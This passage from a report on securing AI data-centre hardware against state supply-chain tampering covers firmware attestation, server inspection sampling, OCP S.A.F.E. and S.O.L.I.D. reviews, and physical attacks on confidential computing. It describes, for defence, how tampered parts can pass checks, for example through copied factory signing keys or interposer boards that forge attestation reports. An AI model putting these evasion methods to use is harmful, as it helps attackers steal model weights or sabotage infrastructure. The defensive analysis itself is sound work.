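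The administration has considered a compromise that would ban only Chinese transceivers capable of 3.2 terabits per second. Production of these is not due to expand until 2028, and installation would start in 2029, so American manufacturers would have time to build capacity. Owners could still fill data centres built before then with slower Chinese transceivers and use them for years. They could reduce the risk by using transceivers from at least two unrelated companies, keeping spares, and installing firmware updates on a few machines before the rest.

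## Inspecting hardware and proving what firmware it runs

Even if a lab knows who made every part of a server, it still has to check whether anyone altered the parts before they arrived. It can do this by requiring proof of which firmware each component is running, and by opening and examining some of the servers.

### How a component proves what it runs

The Open Compute Project is an organisation through which cloud companies and equipment makers share data-centre designs. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) sets out how a server should check the devices inside it. For a network card, the process goes roughly like this:

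1. In the factory, the card generates a secret number and derives a private key from it. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, which then works as a serial number that is very hard to forge.
2. When the card starts, a small protected part of it, called the root of trust, measures the first piece of firmware. A measurement is a checksum of the firmware.
3. The first piece of firmware measures the second before running it, and so on. Malicious code therefore can't erase the record of itself, because the card made that record before the code ran.
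4. The server sends the card a fresh random number. The card signs this number together with its measurements, so an impostor can't pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The server checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the maker, and compares the measurements with the maker's approved values.
6. The server then admits the card, repairs its firmware, isolates it or disables it.

The server can keep the card's main data connection closed until the card passes, so a card that fails cannot read the server's memory. If someone intercepted the card during shipping and changed its firmware, step 5 should expose the change.

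### How a tampered part can still pass

Step 1 is the most exposed. Makers often prefer to generate the secrets on a separate machine and load them into the cards, because that is faster than having each card generate its own. A spy who copies the secrets from that machine can build a device that has a valid certificate but signs false reports. The Open Compute Project recommends that devices generate their own secrets and requires makers to disclose which method they use.

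Generating keys on the chip doesn't remove the problem entirely. A new card has no identity yet, so the factory's signing machine can't verify that a public key came from a genuine card. The Open Compute Project tells designers to assume that attackers fully control the factory's networks, but it also requires this first step to happen in a trusted facility. A state that controls the facility could get a certificate for any device it chose.

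A card is also vulnerable after manufacture until the buyer installs its own key, which the card uses to check later changes to its critical settings. Before then, anyone who gets hold of the card can install their own key and use it to approve malicious changes months later. The buyer should therefore install its key as early as possible, ideally before the card leaves the factory.

Attestation also can't distinguish good firmware from bad if the maker approved both, as AMI did with its vulnerable BMC release. Some buyers have no reference values, so they accept whatever measurements a device gives on first use and watch for changes. This catches tampering after installation, but a part altered before delivery would pass every time.

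Attestation doesn't cover every component. Many older devices don't support it, and a chip that a spy has added to a board would not take part. Measurements cover firmware and settings, not circuits, so a chip with a hardware trojan can run the right firmware and still pass the check. The program that checks the reports also needs protection. The Open Compute Project allows it to run on the BMC, where an intruder with full control could make it accept any report.

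### Opening the server

NIST (2022) demonstrated a way for buyers to check that the components in a laptop or server are genuine. The manufacturer stores information about the machine inside it, and the buyer uses ordinary software tools to check the components against that information. This should expose a part swapped on the way to the customer. But the check depends on the manufacturer's information being right, and it could miss an added part that doesn't report its identity.

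The simplest way to find such a part is to compare the board with one known to be good, by photographing both and measuring voltages and resistances at the same points. Manufacturers sometimes switch to an equivalent component partway through production, so an inspector will find harmless differences and has to explain each one. It can also be hard to obtain a board known to be good. If the factory added the same chip to every board, comparing two of them won't reveal it, and the inspector needs the design files instead.

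X-ray imaging shows the wiring in a board's inner layers and parts hidden beneath others, but not what firmware a chip contains. A malicious chip in the same packaging as the original can look much the same, unless the X-ray is detailed enough to show differences in the silicon and wires inside the package.

Destructive inspection, in which specialists strip a chip layer by layer, reveals more, but only about the chips they destroy, not the ones the lab uses. It works well for detecting a change the factory made to every copy, because a single chip will show it, but very badly for detecting a change to a few chips meant for one customer.

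### How many servers to inspect

Suppose 10 of a lab's 10,000 servers contain an implant and the lab inspects 500 at random. Each tampered server has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%, so the lab has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

More generally, if the lab inspects n of N servers, k servers are tampered, and inspectors recognise a tampered server with probability d, then

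chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − dn/N)ᵏ.

| Servers inspected, out of 10,000 | 10 tampered, perfect inspection | 10 tampered, recognised half the time | 1 tampered, perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 75% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 94% | 50% |

The figures in the third column hold only if each tampered server gives the inspectors a separate chance to find an implant, as it might if they missed some because they were tired or careless. But their equipment might be unable to detect this kind of implant at all. If the chance of that is 50%, inspecting 500 servers finds an implant about 20% of the time, and inspecting all 10,000 finds one at most 50% of the time. In that case, the lab would do better to buy a second kind of test than to open more servers.

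False alarms add to the cost. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of clean servers, a sample of 500 will produce about five false alarms but contain only 0.5 tampered servers on average. Someone has to investigate every alarm, probably with slower and more expensive methods.

A lab can improve these odds by focusing inspections on its most sensitive servers. If only 200 machines ever hold an unencrypted copy of the weights, it could inspect all of those and sample the rest. It should choose the sample after delivery, so that nobody at the supplier knows which servers to leave clean. Inspectors who found one implant would know what to look for in the other 9,999 servers. Even a 40% chance of discovery might deter a state that badly wanted to keep its method secret.

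### Independent review of the design

Inspectors look at finished machines, but the firmware's source code may already contain an implant or a flaw. Few makers want to show that code to every customer. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023) lets an approved outside firm examine the code once for all customers.

A review can have one of three scopes. The first covers the source code and architecture, including hard-coded passwords and debugging functions left in by mistake. The second adds the boundaries between a device's parts, and the third adds resistance to physical attacks. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) report in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that reviewers at their firm recently disturbed a device's main chip to see whether it would skip its firmware checks, and quickly showed that such an attack was plausible.

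After the review, the reviewer can issue a short signed report that lists the remaining vulnerabilities and identifies the firmware version by its hash, the same kind of checksum that attestation uses. A lab can therefore check that a server is running the firmware that the independent reviewer examined. With attestation alone, the lab learns only that the maker approved the firmware.

The programme has some weaknesses. The maker chooses the reviewer, although the Open Compute Project bars firms that the maker controls and can withdraw approval from any that do poor work. The reviews have no pass mark. Kondziela and colleagues add that nothing becomes public unless the maker asks for it, so a maker can keep a bad review private, but it then can't claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. Some makers now have a commercial reason to take part. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a page selling such reviews,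 notes that since October 2025 Microsoft has required a review at least every 12 months from companies that want it to sign certain start-up software.

S.A.F.E. didn't originally specify which protections a device must have. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project filled that gap with S.O.L.I.D., short for Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, lists what it demands. Several items bear directly on the attacks in earlier sections:

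- A separate root-of-trust chip must anchor the server's start-up checks, because a BMC is too complex for the job.
- Devices must refuse older firmware, so that an attacker can't reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw.
- The hardware itself must limit temperature and power, so that an intruder who takes over the software can't physically destroy the machine.
- A card may reach only the parts of the server's memory that it needs.
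- In a data centre that someone else runs, the server must encrypt its links to GPUs and other cards.

Hummel also warns buyers not to rely on memory makers to lock the settings stored on each memory module, because makers have often failed to do so. The server should lock them itself when it starts.

Makers declare their own compliance, and reviewers check the declaration during a S.A.F.E. review, according to Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*. A device can miss a requirement without failing. In that case, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes a review service.

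S.O.L.I.D.'s preferred root of trust is Caliptra, an open-source design started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Anyone can read the design, and chip designers can build it into their own products. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's firmware under S.A.F.E. As with OpenBMC, a mistake in the shared design would affect many makers at once. Each factory also still has to reproduce the design faithfully.

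### Encrypting data while a server uses it

Operators routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but servers normally decrypt it before processing it. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts everything a protected program writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, where the key stays. An administrator or intruder who controls the operating system then sees only encrypted data.

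A lab could use this to guard its weights by storing them encrypted and having its key server release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report showed that the protected program was genuine. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank possible improvements in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth.

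In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In all three, they fitted a small circuit board between a server's processor and one of its memory modules.

Battering RAM, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, used a board that cost about $50. The board behaved normally while the server started, so the server passed its checks. The board then secretly redirected some of the processor's memory requests, which let the researchers access protected data on Intel machines and defeat attestation on AMD ones.

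The WireTap and TEE.fail boards only read the data passing between processor and memory, without altering it. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address identically, so the researchers could recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and from these they then worked out the keys that sign attestation reports. WireTap worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to newer Intel and AMD servers, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers could then forge attestation reports, which they also used to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs.

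Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. That describes the products fairly, but it leaves out attackers in the supply chain. A technician who installs a replacement memory module has the necessary access, and so does anyone who handles the server before delivery.

The boards didn't read a GPU's own memory, which on NVIDIA's data-centre chips is inside the same package as the processor. But a forged report could still cause the key server to send the key for the weights to a machine that the attacker controls. The attacker might even take the signing key from a similar server bought on the open market. Labs can block this by accepting reports only from machines on their own list. An attacker would then have to get a board into one of the lab's own servers, where an inspector who opened the server might well see it.

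### Can screening stop a state that controls suppliers?

Harris and Harris claim that screening is inadequate against an attacker that controls major parts of the supply chain. They redacted the sabotage techniques behind this claim, but the checks described above still allow a partial test of it.

| Tampering | Attestation | Physical inspection | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware altered during shipping | Normally catches it | Only if inspectors read the firmware chip directly | No |
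| Extra chip on a few boards | No, unless it alters firmware | Yes, if the sample includes one and inspectors recognise it | No |
| Extra chip on every board | No, unless it alters firmware | Only with trustworthy design files | No, if the factory added it after the review |
| Backdoor in approved firmware | No | No | Possibly |
| Trojan added to a chip at the plant | No | Only by destructive inspection | No |
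| Signing key copied at the factory | No | No | No, though reviewers can warn about the risk |

The last three rows support Harris and Harris's argument, because a state that controls the chip plant, or the place where devices get their keys, can get past most of these checks. The Crypto AG and pager operations also support it, because ordinary inspection might have missed both.

The most sensitive parts of an AI server come mainly from Taiwanese and American companies, and public evidence doesn't show that China controls their production. China is stronger in making circuit boards, optical transceivers, and power and cooling equipment. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding an extra chip on a board. A power or cooling controller may not be able to attest to its firmware, but it is much simpler than a GPU, so specialists could take several apart.

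If a factory alters every board, thoroughly comparing one board with the design files could expose the whole operation. If it alters only a few, an inspector can compare a suspect board with thousands of clean ones.

The claim is right if "adequate" means certain to catch everything. The public evidence doesn't show that screening is useless against China, or that a redacted technique defeats all of these checks together. An engineer with a security clearance could find out whether the technique does so by testing it against a lab's actual inspection procedure.

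### Designs that tolerate a compromised part

In a footnote, Harris and Harris also suggest designing systems so that some parts can be compromised without harm. Their example is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, to control what the chip can send and receive. They say such schemes "may" make it safe to use certain components even if someone has tampered with them in certain ways. That caution is appropriate because the technology is still at the research stage.

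Engineers already use simpler versions of the idea when they encrypt traffic before it reaches the network card, or limit how much of the memory each card can access. RAND also proposes formally verifying the rules by which the isolated parts of its data-centre design communicate. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design has certain properties. The proof would cover only the design, so the lab would still need to inspect the chip that a factory makes from it.

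A lab can also check a chip's answers by repeating a random sample of its calculations on chips from another maker. If the lab repeated 1% of them and a trojan had corrupted 500, it would have a 99% chance of repeating at least one corrupted calculation. If the trojan had corrupted only one, the chance would be 1%. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the lab would have to tell a small malicious change from ordinary rounding. The comparison would not detect a chip that copies data while calculating correctly.

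All these designs still require the lab to trust some part, such as the encryption device, the one-way link or the machine that compares the answers. But there may be only a few dozen of these parts to inspect, instead of 10,000 servers. A lab could order spares from several makers, destroy a random sample to examine the circuits, and X-ray the rest. Inspecting a whole data centre this way would be too expensive.

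To speed up research on hardware defences, IAPS recommends that the US Defense Department have its research agency, DARPA, create two programme manager posts, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain.

Isolation protects much less against sabotage, because 10,000 identical chips could still all stop working on a date set in their circuits. Testers could check for this by setting the clocks forward on a few machines, but that would not trigger a trojan that counts its own hours of operation.
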